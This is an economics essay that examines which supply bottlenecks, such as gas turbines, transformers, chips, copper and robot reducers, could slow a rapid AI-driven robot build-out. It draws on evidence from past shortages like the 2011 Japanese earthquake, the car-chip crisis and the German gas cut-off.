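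These averages probably exaggerate the problem, because they give a workshop with three suppliers the same weight as a large manufacturer. Among firms with more than 35 suppliers, which likely account for much more of total output, the overlap in spending was still low, at about 35 percent.

The researchers then tested whether the differences affect a forecast. They treated the fall in each firm's employment between January and May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, as a cut in its production. They simulated how the cuts would spread to suppliers and customers, once through the network of firms and once through a table of 86 industries made from the same data. The estimated loss of output was 11.5 percent with the firm network and 9.6 percent with the industry table. They also reshuffled the cuts among firms 1,000 times while keeping each industry's total the same. The industry table gave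 9.6 percent every time, but the firm network gave losses ranging from 10.5 to 15.3 percent, so the industry table missed up to 37 percent of the loss.

An obvious suspicion is that the simulation makes firms too dependent on particular inputs. In the published version, Diem and colleagues therefore repeated it with two more flexible models:

| How firms respond to a shortage | Loss in the industry table | Range of losses in the firm network |
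|---|---|---|
| Some inputs are essential | 9.6% | 10.5–15.3% |
| Any input can replace any other | 5.5% | 9.5–10.8% |
| Prices adjust and firms partly switch inputs | 5.5% | 5.8–8.2% |

The last row measures the loss of GDP, and the other two measure the loss of sales between firms. The industry table underestimated the loss in every case, so rigid recipes can't be the whole explanation. Much of the error comes from the pattern of links between firms. Suppose an industry has two firms, one supplying only carmakers and the other only power companies. When the second firm fails, power companies bear the whole loss, but an industry table spreads it over both groups of customers.

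The errors were especially large in some of the sectors that matter most for Binder. The industry table underestimated losses by an average of about 60 percent in electronics, 54 percent in machinery and 50 percent in metal products, which together make up about 30 percent of output in his maximum-growth composition. In oil refining, the table overestimated the loss by 87 percent.

This is the best available evidence that industry averages hide a great deal, but it concerns a sudden fall in production, whereas Binder asks how fast production can rise over several years. Diem and colleagues expect aggregation to distort forecasts of long-run growth even more, but they did not test this. Firms also have more time to adapt over several years. *Supply chain network rewiring dynamics at the firm-level* (Reisch, Borsos and Thurner, 2026) reports, using the same kind of Hungarian data, that 55 percent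 of the supply links present in one year are gone the next. Over a four-year transition, most firms would change most of their suppliers. That would remove many bottlenecks that depend on a single firm, but it would not help when every maker of a product is already working at full capacity.

The data may also make firms look more different than they are, because they list each firm under a single industry, even if it makes several kinds of product, and leave out foreign trade. If one of two identical firms buys its steel at home and the other imports it, their recorded spending will differ. Diem and colleagues think the missing trade data matter less than they might, because Belgian data show that only a small fraction of firms import or export directly. They also acknowledge that some industry-level models have forecast well and that firm-level models need far more data.

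### Imports

Foreign trade can hide missing capacity even when the sector as a whole looks self-sufficient. Suppose the country that makes 95 appliances and 5 transformers a year exports 15 appliances and imports 15 transformers. It then uses 80 appliances and 20 transformers a year. The sector's exports equal its imports, so a table that records only net trade shows zero, even though the country depends on imports for most of its transformers.

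Binder's transition model keeps net exports at today's level, so if power companies want to double their use of transformers to 40, the 20 extra ones have to come from domestic factories. In the merged table, the sector must grow 20 percent, from 100 units to 120. But domestic transformer output must rise fivefold, from 5 to 25, which takes about two years and four months at one doubling a year.

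This makes the model's limits on supply too tight in one respect and too loose in another. It rules out extra imports, which a real country would try first. But it also assumes the country can make at home whatever it now imports, using plants that actually make something else. The two errors could roughly cancel for a product that many countries export and could quickly make more of. If only one or two foreign firms make the product and they are already at full capacity, extra imports won't be available, so the only remaining error is that the model overstates what the country can make at home.

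Treating the whole world as one economy would remove the trade problem, since the world imports nothing. The other errors would remain, because a world table also needs sectors, and tables that cover many countries usually have fewer of them than the American one. The 2016 version of the World Input-Output Database has 56 industries.

### What finer data could settle

The easiest test would be to split a few sectors in the transition model. Solving it with all 398 sectors may be impractical, but adding ten or twenty suspected bottleneck products to the 71 sectors would take much less work. The detailed US tables already record what many such products are made from and who buys them. Each product would need its own starting capacity, and the model would have to list its imports separately from its exports. The main difficulty would be choosing the products, since a bottleneck that nobody thought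 of would stay hidden.

Capital needs are harder to measure because the official tables cover only broad industries. Someone would have to collect figures from individual plants on what their equipment cost and how much it can produce. These figures should also be in physical units. If the dollar value of transformer sales doubles, that might mean twice as many transformers or the same number at twice the price, and the second is quite likely in a shortage.

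In Complexity Science Hub's *VAT data could help countries prepare better for crises supply chain*, Diem argues that once companies are combined into one sector, it is no longer possible to work out who an outage will really affect. Maps of the supply links between individual firms could identify products with only one or two suppliers. Hungary has such a map, as do Japan (1.1 million firms) and Belgium (800,000). Tax records can supply these links, but they show how much a firm sells today, not how quickly it could expand. They would have to be combined with data on construction times, order backlogs and the machines each supplier needs.

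Binder's estimate would be considerably stronger if power output still doubled in about four years in a model with separate rows for the most likely bottlenecks. If doubling took six or seven years instead, the model would also show which product to expand first.

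## What happened when a small input ran short?

Past shortages show how much damage the lack of one product can do and how long firms take to work around it. Economists have looked especially closely at the shortage of parts that followed the earthquake and tsunami off north-east Japan on 11 March 2011. The disaster was unexpected and struck one region, so researchers can compare firms that lost suppliers with similar firms that did not.

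### The 2011 earthquake

Power cuts and damaged ports spread the disruption well beyond the flooded towns. Japanese manufacturing output fell by about 15 percentage points within a month and took until July to return to its trend. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar followed the effect to the American factories of Japanese companies in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (2015). Parts from Japan made up about 22 percent of these companies' input costs, compared with 1 percent for other firms. The researchers compared the Japanese companies month by month with other multinationals of similar size in similar industries. US records don't include each firm's monthly output, so the researchers used each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico as a stand-in.

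Output fell almost one for one with imports of parts and was 53 percent below normal by May. Counts of cars actually built confirm the drop. Production at the North American plants of Toyota, Honda and three other Japanese carmakers was almost 60 percent below trend in May and close to normal by September.

Imported parts from all countries made up about 35 percent of these companies' costs. With an elasticity of substitution of one between these parts and other inputs, halving their supply would cut output by a little over a fifth. Output actually fell by about half, close to the drop expected with fixed recipes like those in Binder's model. Boehm and his co-authors estimate an elasticity of 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and of only 0.03 between materials as a whole and the firm's labour and capital. Other American firms that bought from Japan found substitutes more easily, with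 elasticities between materials of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. One likely reason is that the Japanese companies bought mostly from their parent firms, which make specialised parts that nobody else sells.

These parts were a large expense for the factories that used them, but a tiny one for the United States. Total American manufacturing output fell by only about 1 percent.

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the same disaster inside Japan, using records of who supplies whom for about half of all Japanese firms. The four worst-hit prefectures produced 4.6 percent of national output, and their growth fell by 2.2 percentage points. That alone would have lowered national growth by 0.1 points, but national growth fell by 0.43. Compared with firms further away in the supply network, firms that bought from the disaster area lost 3.8 points of sales growth, and their customers lost 2.8. Firms that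 supplied the disaster area lost 3.1 points, and their own suppliers lost 2.1.

Carvalho and his co-authors fitted a model to these data and estimate that the disaster lowered Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points. They estimate that the drop would have been 0.21 points without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country. The exact size of the spillover is uncertain because the records show which firms trade with each other but not how much, so the researchers filled in the amounts from industry tables.

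*Heterogeneity in Sectoral Production and the Macro Effect of Sectoral Shocks* (Gosselin, 2025) gives an example that helps explain why losses spread so far. Each firm in a chain combines the previous firm's product with one other input of equal importance. If the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs is one, a 10 percent loss halves at every step and is only 0.3 percent after five steps. If nothing can replace the missing product, the last firm in the chain loses the full 10 percent. In Japan, the losses were only about a quarter smaller for the customers' own customers than for the customers themselves.

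### Hulten's theorem and its limits

As a formula, Hulten's theorem from the previous section is

change in total output = (industry's sales / GDP) × change in its productivity

The reasoning is that the price buyers pay for one more unit of a product matches what that unit is worth to them, so if they lose one unit, they lose about what they paid for it. This holds for a small loss because buyers first give up the uses they value least. In a large shortage, they also have to give up uses worth far more than the old price.

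*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) corrects Hulten's formula for this. When an input is hard to replace, its price rises by a larger percentage than its quantity falls, so its sales share grows as the shortage deepens. The correction uses the average of the shares before and during the shortage. If the elasticity of substitution is one, the share stays constant and no correction is needed.

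They apply this to the oil crises of the 1970s. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6 percent in 1979, an average of 4.7 percent. Between 1973 and 1980, oil production fell about 13 percent short of its usual growth. The estimated loss of world output is then

Hulten's theorem: 1.8% × 13% = 0.23%

with the correction: 4.7% × 13% = 0.61%

The corrected loss is almost three times as large but still less than 1 percent of world output. The 13 percent is the least certain number here, because it depends on how fast production would have grown without the crises.

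Baqaee and Farhi also simulated the US economy with 88 industries. A large drop in the productivity of oil and gas extraction did much more harm than an equal drop in retail trade, although the two industries have similar sales. A rise in oil and gas productivity also helped the economy less than an equal drop hurt it. This matters for a boom because a surplus of most inputs can't make up for a shortage of one.

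Still, a very cheap input does serious harm only if the elasticity is close to zero. The table shows how much output falls when an input that accounts for 0.1 percent of costs runs short while the supply of everything else stays the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if a fifth of the input is missing | Output lost if half is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
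| 0.03 | 2.6% | 38% |
| 0 | 20% | 50% |

Estimates of the elasticity for Japanese companies in 2011 include both 0.2 and 0.03. If an economy lost half its supply of the input, its output would barely fall at 0.2 but would drop by more than a third at 0.03. Economists can't yet measure elasticities well enough to tell such cases apart reliably. Carvalho and his co-authors note that the margin of error around the 0.03 estimate extends up to 0.67.

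A higher price for a cheap input does little damage. If the price of a $5 chip in a $30,000 car rises to $50, the car costs 0.15 percent more to make. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that, in general, the danger lies in losing the input itself. Carmakers experienced this in 2021, when they couldn't get enough chips.

### Car chips and magnets

In the spring of 2020, carmakers cut their orders for chips because they expected the pandemic to depress sales. Chipmakers sold the freed capacity to makers of computers and other electronics. When car sales recovered later that year, chipmakers had little capacity left. Many of the missing parts were simple microcontrollers that cost a few dollars and run things like windows and brakes.

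In September 2021 the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the chip shortage would cause carmakers to build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year, about 9 percent of what they would otherwise have built, and lose $210 billion in revenue. Even if each missing vehicle lacked $100 worth of chips, carmakers lost about $270 in sales for every dollar of missing chips. The economy as a whole lost less than carmakers did in sales, because carmakers also bought less steel and fewer parts, which other industries could use. World vehicle production fell from about 92 million in 2019 to 80 million in 2021 and did not regain its old level until 2023, though the pandemic accounts for part of that gap.

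The shortage lasted so long partly because the chips came from older production lines that earned their owners little. A new chip plant takes two years or more to build, and few companies wanted to build one for cheap products that might soon be plentiful again. A fire at a Japanese chip plant in March 2021 worsened the shortage.

Carmakers found ways to adapt. Tesla rewrote its software so that its cars could use other microcontrollers, General Motors sold some cars without heated seats, and many firms kept their scarce chips for their most profitable models. Toyota had built up stocks of chips after the 2011 earthquake, so it held out longer than its rivals, but in September 2021 it too had to cut planned production by 40 percent.

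The 2025 shortage of rare-earth magnets was much briefer. These small, very strong magnets are used in electric motors, and most of them come from China. Akimitsu scores rare-earth processing at 8,100 on an index that reaches 10,000 when one country does all the work, which corresponds to a share of about 90 percent. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals and for magnets that contain them. By May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift model in Japan.

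By August, China's magnet exports were higher than a year before. The Chinese factories had never lost the ability to make magnets, so exports could resume as soon as officials issued licences. The episode therefore doesn't show how long it takes to build new capacity, but it does show that some car plants had less than two months' supply in reserve.

### German gas

Some feared shortages turn out to do limited harm. In 2021 Russia supplied more than half of Germany's natural gas. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the head of the chemical company BASF warned that suddenly losing this gas could destroy the German economy. A group of economists led by Rüdiger Bachmann, including Baqaee, disagreed. They estimated in March 2022 that ending all Russian energy imports would cost Germany 0.5 to 3 percent of GDP.

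Russia reduced deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in June and stopped them around the beginning of September. *The Power of Substitution* (2023), by Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, reports that Germans then cut their gas use by about 20 percent, with industry saving 26 percent and households 17 percent, and that the country had only a mild recession. Two of the three had worked on the earlier estimate and so had a stake in the answer, but the predicted collapse clearly did not happen.

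Germany replaced much of the Russian gas with gas from other countries and opened its first terminal for liquefied gas in December 2022, ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Some factories switched to oil. Chemical companies made less ammonia, which takes a great deal of gas, and imported it instead. Output in the most energy-intensive industries fell sharply, but German industry as a whole held up much better because the firms that used their products could import them. Gas was almost impossible to replace inside German ammonia plants but fairly easy to replace one step further down the supply chain.

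Germany was also lucky that the winter was mild and that it had the summer to fill its gas stores. It could outbid poorer countries for liquefied gas, and some of them, including Pakistan, went short. Part of what looked like substitution in Germany was therefore a shortage shifted to other countries.

### Substitution over months and years

As in the German case, firms generally replace materials much more easily when they have more time. Carvalho and his co-authors compare estimates over different periods. Over a few months, the study of Japanese parts in America found elasticities of substitution between materials of 0.2 to 0.62. Over the year after the earthquake, Carvalho and his co-authors estimate 1.18 for Japanese firms. Over seven years, a study of Indian factories by Peter and Ruane found 4.7 to 8.

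This is plausible because firms can do more with more time. Within a month, a carmaker can use up its stocks. Within a year, it can often find another supplier. Carvalho and colleagues found in an earlier version of their study that firms with partners in the disaster area tended to form new trading links. Within seven years, the carmaker can redesign the car.

A scarce input eventually limits growth if the long-run elasticity of substitution is below one, as in the previous section's example. If the elasticity is above one, the input's share of costs shrinks as firms move away from it, and the rest of the economy can keep growing without it.

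Gosselin's results are less encouraging. He used yearly changes in what 66 US industries spent on one another's products from 1997 to 2023 to estimate how easily each industry could replace one purchased input with another. The estimated elasticity of substitution was below one in every industry and every year.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Carvalho and his co-authors measured substitution between the products of individual firms, many of which do the same job. A manufacturer can buy steel from another mill, but it can't use paper instead of steel. Baqaee and Farhi draw the same distinction. Peter and Ruane's figures are harder to reconcile because they also concern broad categories of materials. They may reflect the longer period, but one study of one country is weak evidence that a robot economy could replace any material within a few years.

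Firms also have less room to cut their use of materials as a whole. The elasticity of substitution between materials as a group and labour and capital is about 0.6 in both the Japanese and the Indian study. More workers and machines can reduce scrap and defects, but they can't make a car without materials. A later section covers how far machines can replace people.

Supply can adapt as well. Akimitsu finds that for every mineral with reported reserves, the reserves are spread over more countries than the refining. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, comes almost entirely from one country, but it is a trace by-product of aluminium ores found in many places. Countries that lack refineries could build them, which would take years but would not require finding new deposits.

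### Uneven progress among suppliers

Bottlenecks can also slow innovation. Electric cars needed better batteries as well as better software and motors, and for decades batteries held them back. In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023) tested whether this happens generally. For each of 462 American manufacturing industries, they measured how unevenly productivity grew among its suppliers between 1977 and 2007. Productivity here means output for a given amount of labour, capital and materials.

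Productivity grew more slowly in industries whose suppliers had more uneven productivity growth, even when the suppliers' average growth was the same. Doubling the variance of suppliers' productivity growth was associated with about 0.9 percentage points less productivity growth in the industry they supplied. The variance rose over the period, mainly because productivity grew faster in computers and electronics than in other industries. The estimates imply that manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if the variance had stayed at its 1977 to 1987 level.

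Something else could have affected both an industry and its suppliers, so the three economists used technological progress in other countries to predict how uneven American suppliers would be, and got very similar results. They also found the same pattern in patents. Future unevenness among suppliers did not predict an industry's current growth, though it might have if both followed a common trend. These checks make the direction of the effect credible, but its size is harder to believe because it would explain almost all of the slowdown in manufacturing productivity, leaving almost nothing for other causes such as weaker competition or ideas becoming harder to find.

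The leading bottlenecks on their list include electronic connectors and basic inorganic chemicals. Neither would get much attention in a forecast of what AI can do. If AI improved software and chips much faster than products like these, industries that need both kinds of input would gain less than the average rate of progress implies.

Baqaee and Farhi found a related effect over a longer period. Industries whose productivity grows slowly take up a rising share of sales, which lowers average productivity growth. They estimate that this took 20 percentage points off total US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014, or about 0.3 points a year. A drag of that size would matter little in an economy growing by 60 percent a year, but it could be much larger if the expansion were more uneven across industries.

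### A shortage during an expansion

A fast-growing economy would differ from these cases because nothing has to disappear for a shortage to develop. An input runs short when its supply grows more slowly than everything that needs it. Suppose that the supply of all other inputs doubles every year, while one input that starts at 0.1 percent of costs can grow by only 20 percent a year. After one year, there is 40 percent less of it relative to everything else, a much larger gap than carmakers faced in 2021. The table gives total output as a multiple of its starting level:

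| Time | All other inputs | Scarce input | Output at elasticity 0.03 | Output at elasticity 0.2 | Output at elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 years | 8 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| 5 years | 32 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 14 | 32 |

A shortage of a cheap input could hold back the boom from its first year if firms adapt no better than the Japanese factories in America did in the spring of 2011. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.2, the shortage hardly matters for three years, but by the fifth year output is less than half what it would otherwise be. At an elasticity of one, the shortage never matters. Elasticities seem to rise over time, so such shortages would do most of their damage early, before firms had found other suppliers or changed their designs. Later, only inputs that engineers had failed to replace would still limit growth.

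Firms would also have more warning than they had in 2011. They could see demand rising and order new plants in advance, and they would keep their existing supply. But the car-chip shortage shows that warning isn't always enough. Firms knew by early 2021 that chips were scarce, yet the owners of the old production lines still hesitated to expand, much as American toolmakers had around 1940.

In other ways an expansion is harder to cope with than a sudden loss. After the earthquake, carmakers needed only as many parts as before, so the shortage ended when the old factories reopened. In a boom, the amount needed keeps rising, and a new plant that would have ended the shortage this year may cover only half of next year's needs. A stockpile that would last six months at today's rate of use would last about three weeks after use had doubled every year for three years. Germany was able to buy gas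 and ammonia from countries that had some to spare, but that would be much harder if every industrial country were expanding at once.

In Binder's transition, electricity output takes about four years to double. The shortage of car chips took about two years to clear. A similar shortage could delay the doubling by up to two years if it affected something every power station needs and nobody had started building new capacity to make it in advance. If only some power stations needed the product, or engineers could design it out within a year, the delay would be months at most.

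## Which inputs would run short first in a robot build-out?

An input can run short in the first years of a boom because few factories make it, or several doublings later because expanding its supply takes too much energy or uses up the best deposits. Gas turbines are already scarce in 2026, before robots have noticeably increased demand.

### Gas turbines and the grid

American customers now wait six years on average for a gas turbine, according to Reuters' *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines*. The average wait was about two years in 2021, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. Customers ordered about 103 gigawatts of turbines in 2025, 72 percent more than the year before, but the world's factories can make 60 to 70 gigawatts a year. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large power station.

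GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power together supply more than three-quarters of the gas plants under construction, according to the energy think tank RMI. GE Vernova has a backlog of 116 GW and is taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). Siemens Energy has a backlog of nearly 70 GW and lead times of three years or more (Penrod, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, 2026). Together, these two backlogs equal nearly three years of world gas turbine production. Mitsubishi Power's order books are full through 2030 (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026).

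A robot company with enough money could shorten its wait by buying someone else's place in the queue, but that would not increase the number of turbines produced. According to cash.ch's *Flugzeugtriebwerke für KI*, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expect yearly production capacity to reach 87 GW in 2028 and 111 GW in 2030, which is less than one doubling in four years. The United States generates about 500 GW on average. If it bought every gas turbine in the world at these rates and ran them all nonstop, doubling its power supply would take four to six years, depending on how many of the plants also used their exhaust heat.

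Turbine makers could expand faster than they plan to. Average prices rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months, according to a March 2026 column in Utility Dive, which gives them a strong reason to do so. But the column also says that turbine demand collapsed after the dot-com boom and left the industry with too many factories, so expanding quickly is risky. The makers also depend on specialists in precision casting and protective coatings, and on rare metals such as rhenium and hafnium. If the casting shops have to grow before the turbine factories can, output will rise in steps.

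Some buyers are already ordering substitutes. The data-centre company Crusoe ordered 13 turbines derived from jet engines, with a combined output of 0.65 GW. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* gives delivery times of 18 to 36 months for smaller turbines and one to three years for piston engines. An analyst told Reuters that there are too few used turbines to make much difference.

Solar panels are the only substitute available on a very large scale. The world's solar factories, most of them in China, can make more than 1,000 GW of panels a year. Because of nights and clouds, those panels would supply about 200 GW on average, two to three times as much as a year's production of gas turbines would.

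Nearly every large power source needs transformers, and Foley & Lardner put the wait for large ones at one to three years. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50 percent by 2030, but in Binder's model the entire power supply doubles in about the same time. New high-voltage lines take longer than transformers, so a factory with its own power plant next door could open long before one that has to wait for a line.

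### Payback times

Building solar panels also takes a lot of energy, which matters more the faster an economy grows. An industry's payback time is how long its capital must run to produce as much of the industry's own product as was used to build it, directly and through suppliers. Suppose power stations have a payback time of one month, so that each generates as much electricity in a month as was used to make it, including its steel and turbines. An economy that depends on these stations can't grow faster than 12 per year, because at that rate all their electricity would go into building more stations.

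Binder calculates payback times for an economy that runs its plants around the clock and has dropped the buildings and equipment that only human workers need. In the second column, electricity replaces all fossil fuel and solar panels generate it:

| | Today's energy sources | Solar electricity only |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.11 years | 0.01 years |
| Electric power | 0.08 years | 1.57 years |
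| Machine tools | 0.08 years | 0.08 years |
| Iron and steel | 0.05 years | 0.05 years |
| Computing | 0.03 years | 0.03 years |
| **Maximum growth rate per year** | **1.15** | **0.48** |

The payback time for electric power is only a month in the first column, although a power company would need more than seven years of revenue to copy its plant. Most of that revenue would go to machinery and construction work, and little of it to electricity.

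A payback time gives an upper limit on growth, and the whole economy usually grows far more slowly. In the earlier two-industry example, each industry has a payback time of 0.59 years, which would allow growth of 1.7 a year. The economy grows at only half that rate because each industry also has to supply the other's expansion.

The limit is much tighter with solar power, because a solar plant needs nearly all of its energy before it generates anything, whereas a gas plant uses most of its energy as fuel while it runs. Solar's energy payback time of 1.57 years caps growth at 0.64 per year. The economy grows at 0.48 per year, doubling every 1.4 years instead of every seven months.

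This would already be noticeable in the first doubling. Building enough solar plants to double the power supply takes energy equal to 1.57 years of today's output. Spread over four years, that is about two-fifths of today's supply every year, while households and existing factories still need theirs. (Panels that lasted only a year could need much less energy, but nobody makes them on a large scale.)

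Binder finds that if energy cost nothing, the maximum growth rate would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit growth.

### Oil, gas and electrification

Fossil fuels allow faster growth, but oil would run short after a few doublings. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, people have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that a third of the oil already used, about 500 billion barrels, went into building today's capital. Building the same amount again would take another 500 billion, and other uses during the build-out would bring the total to between 700 and 1,000 billion. An economy five times as large would need at least 2,500 billion barrels, which is more than remain.

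Five hundred billion barrels looks too high. The world uses about 36 billion barrels a year, and by Binder's own assumptions at most half of that goes into capital goods. If the world owns capital worth three years of output, as the United States does, and invests a quarter of its output, it takes twelve years to build as much capital as it already has. Copying that capital should therefore take around 200 billion barrels. The remaining oil would then last for nearly three doublings of the capital stock instead of about two, not counting other uses of oil.

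Natural gas would last longer, because people have used only 16 percent of the recoverable supply. Binder expects it to become a limit when the economy is eight to ten times its present size. Coal would not run out at any plausible scale, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

A growing economy would therefore have to switch to electricity at some point. The first part of Binder's series estimates what this costs in growth by giving the whole grid a single power source. The maximum rate with fossil fuels is 0.79 per year, and the alternatives are:

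| Costs in | Solar | Solar with four-hour batteries | Wind | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 2030 (projected) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 2035 (projected) | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

At 2030 costs, switching from fossil fuels to solar with batteries lengthens the doubling time from about eleven months to a year and a half. It may be longer still, because the calculation assumes that plants run day and night, and a four-hour battery can't power a factory through the night. Staying with fossil fuels also slows growth once the easy deposits are gone. If oil and gas extraction needs five times as much capital, the growth rate with fossil fuels falls to 0.58.

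The rates in the table are not directly comparable with the 1.15 and 0.48 above, because the table's calculation includes the offices, driver cabs and other things that human workers need, and uses different cost data for solar. The leaner economy without these things should grow faster with any power source, but its rate with solar is only 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the table for solar without batteries. Binder doesn't reconcile the two results. They imply that relying on present-day solar would reduce the growth rate by anywhere from a quarter to more than half.

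Replacing all fossil fuel would also raise electricity demand by 42 percent, even if the economy didn't grow. In Binder's transition model with plants running around the clock, supplying the extra electricity would take about eight months beyond the first doubling. Since gas would last through the first few doublings, the switch could wait until there were more factories to carry it out.

### Copper and other minerals

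Miners tend to use the richest ore first. The average copper ore was about 2 percent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 percent today. When the grade halves, a mine must dig up and crush twice as much rock per tonne of copper, so it needs about twice the equipment. Smelting costs stay the same, because mills first concentrate every ore to a standard grade.

Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. Binder assumes that doubling the world's capital would take another 800 million, and he works out how poor the ore would get:

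| Size of the economy | Grade of the poorest ore mined | Capital needed per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.37% | 1.4 times today's |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

At concentrations below about 0.1 percent, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and getting it out of ordinary rock would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as getting it from ore.

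Growth can slow considerably if extraction needs more capital, but most of the effect comes from oil and gas. The maximum growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.70 if all mining and drilling needs twice as much capital, and to 0.50 if it needs five times as much. Under Binder's realistic estimates for metals alone, the rate falls by only about 0.02.

This covers the effect of poorer ore but not the time it takes to open a mine. The world produces 23 million tonnes of copper a year, so adding 800 million tonnes in four years would take almost nine times today's output. A robot boom would not have to duplicate the wiring in every house, but even a quarter of that amount would take more than double today's output. New copper mines often take more than a decade to go from discovery to first production, and much of that time goes to exploration and permits. In Binder's transition model, a mine takes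 as long to build as a factory.

Aluminium makes a copper shortage much less serious. It conducts 61 percent as well as copper, so an aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use it. Aluminium motors and transformers are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones, which is acceptable in most factories but awkward inside a robot's arm. The ore is practically unlimited, and smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15,000 kilowatt-hours. Smelting enough to replace all the copper now mined each year would take about 170 billion kilowatt-hours, less than 1 percent of the world's annual electricity.

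Dysprosium may be harder to replace. This rare-earth metal helps strong magnets withstand heat, and it comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. Miners can't produce it without also producing 50 to 100 times as much of other rare earths. Ferrite magnets contain no dysprosium, but they are only about a tenth as strong by the usual measure, so motors that use them are heavier. The extra weight would be a nuisance in robots but not in power stations. The export restrictions of 2025 have already given manufacturers a reason to look for alternatives.

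### Chips and memory

Few industries are as concentrated as advanced chipmaking. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes 70 percent of leading-edge chips, and Taiwan has 92 percent of advanced manufacturing capacity, according to figures compiled from other publications in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025). The paper reports that a new plant costs more than $20 billion and takes five years to build. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all the fast memory in AI servers, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

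How much this would slow a robot boom depends on how much computing a robot needs. On Binder's central assumption, a server with eight AI chips can run 30 robots at once. Twenty million robots would then need about 670,000 servers, costing $280 billion at $425,000 each. That is less than the world now spends on AI data centres in a year. Servers for enough robots to replace the American workforce of about 160 million people would cost roughly $520 billion.

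If the central assumption is right, chips would hardly delay the boom, especially since robot owners could outbid people who use AI for less valuable work. But if each worker's tasks took ten times as much computing, the cost for the whole workforce would exceed $5 trillion, and buyers would probably have to wait several years for new chip plants. The only substitute for advanced processors is a larger number of older chips, which companies could use if they had enough electricity. Chips are the most uncertain input here because nobody knows how much computing a capable robot will need.

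### Robot parts

Factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI (Denain and Rivière, 2026). IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* cites a bank's forecast of 18,000. In Binder's transition model, the United States has more than 20 million robots around the fourth year.

80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* uses the weight of the world's car output to estimate how many robots could be made. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms in total. If half of that capacity could make robots of 80 kilograms each, it would produce more than 800 million robots a year.

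Denain and Rivière instead counted the parts. For each component, they divided the world's yearly production by the number that one humanoid needs:

| Component | Humanoids per year if robots got the entire supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
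| Ball screws | 2,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,500,000 |

A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, compact gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a joint's slow, strong movement. The current supply of reducers would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year, 30 times the number made in 2025 but less than a thousandth of the weight-based estimate. The car industry has plenty of steel and assembly space, but few of the small, precise gears that robots need.

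Reducer production can expand. The parts need precision of micrometres rather than nanometres, so factories can make them without clean rooms, and Chinese firms are already investing heavily. Software could also make up for the limits of simpler hands, which have fewer joints and need fewer reducers, but hands as complex as those Tesla is developing could triple the number of reducers per robot.

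Denain and Rivière imagine that demand suddenly becomes almost unlimited at the end of 2027. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. Ten million a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. A new plant takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, but two years or more in most Western countries.

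The plausible range comes fairly close to Binder's path. If annual production grows steadily from about 200,000 humanoids at the end of 2027 to between 5 and 10 million at the end of 2030, then doubles during 2031, the world will have made 12 to 22 million by the end of 2031. At the rates that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable, it would have made only 4 to 7 million by then and would reach 20 million one to two years later than in Binder's model. But these totals are for the whole world, while Binder's 20 million robots are all in the United States, so the real gap is larger.

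Denain and Rivière's analysis is narrow because it leaves out robots that help build more robots and assumes that ordinary human engineers run the expansion. In the early years, a robot shortage also wouldn't stop factories, because people could keep doing the jobs that the missing robots would have taken over. A year's delay in robots would therefore set growth back by less than a year.

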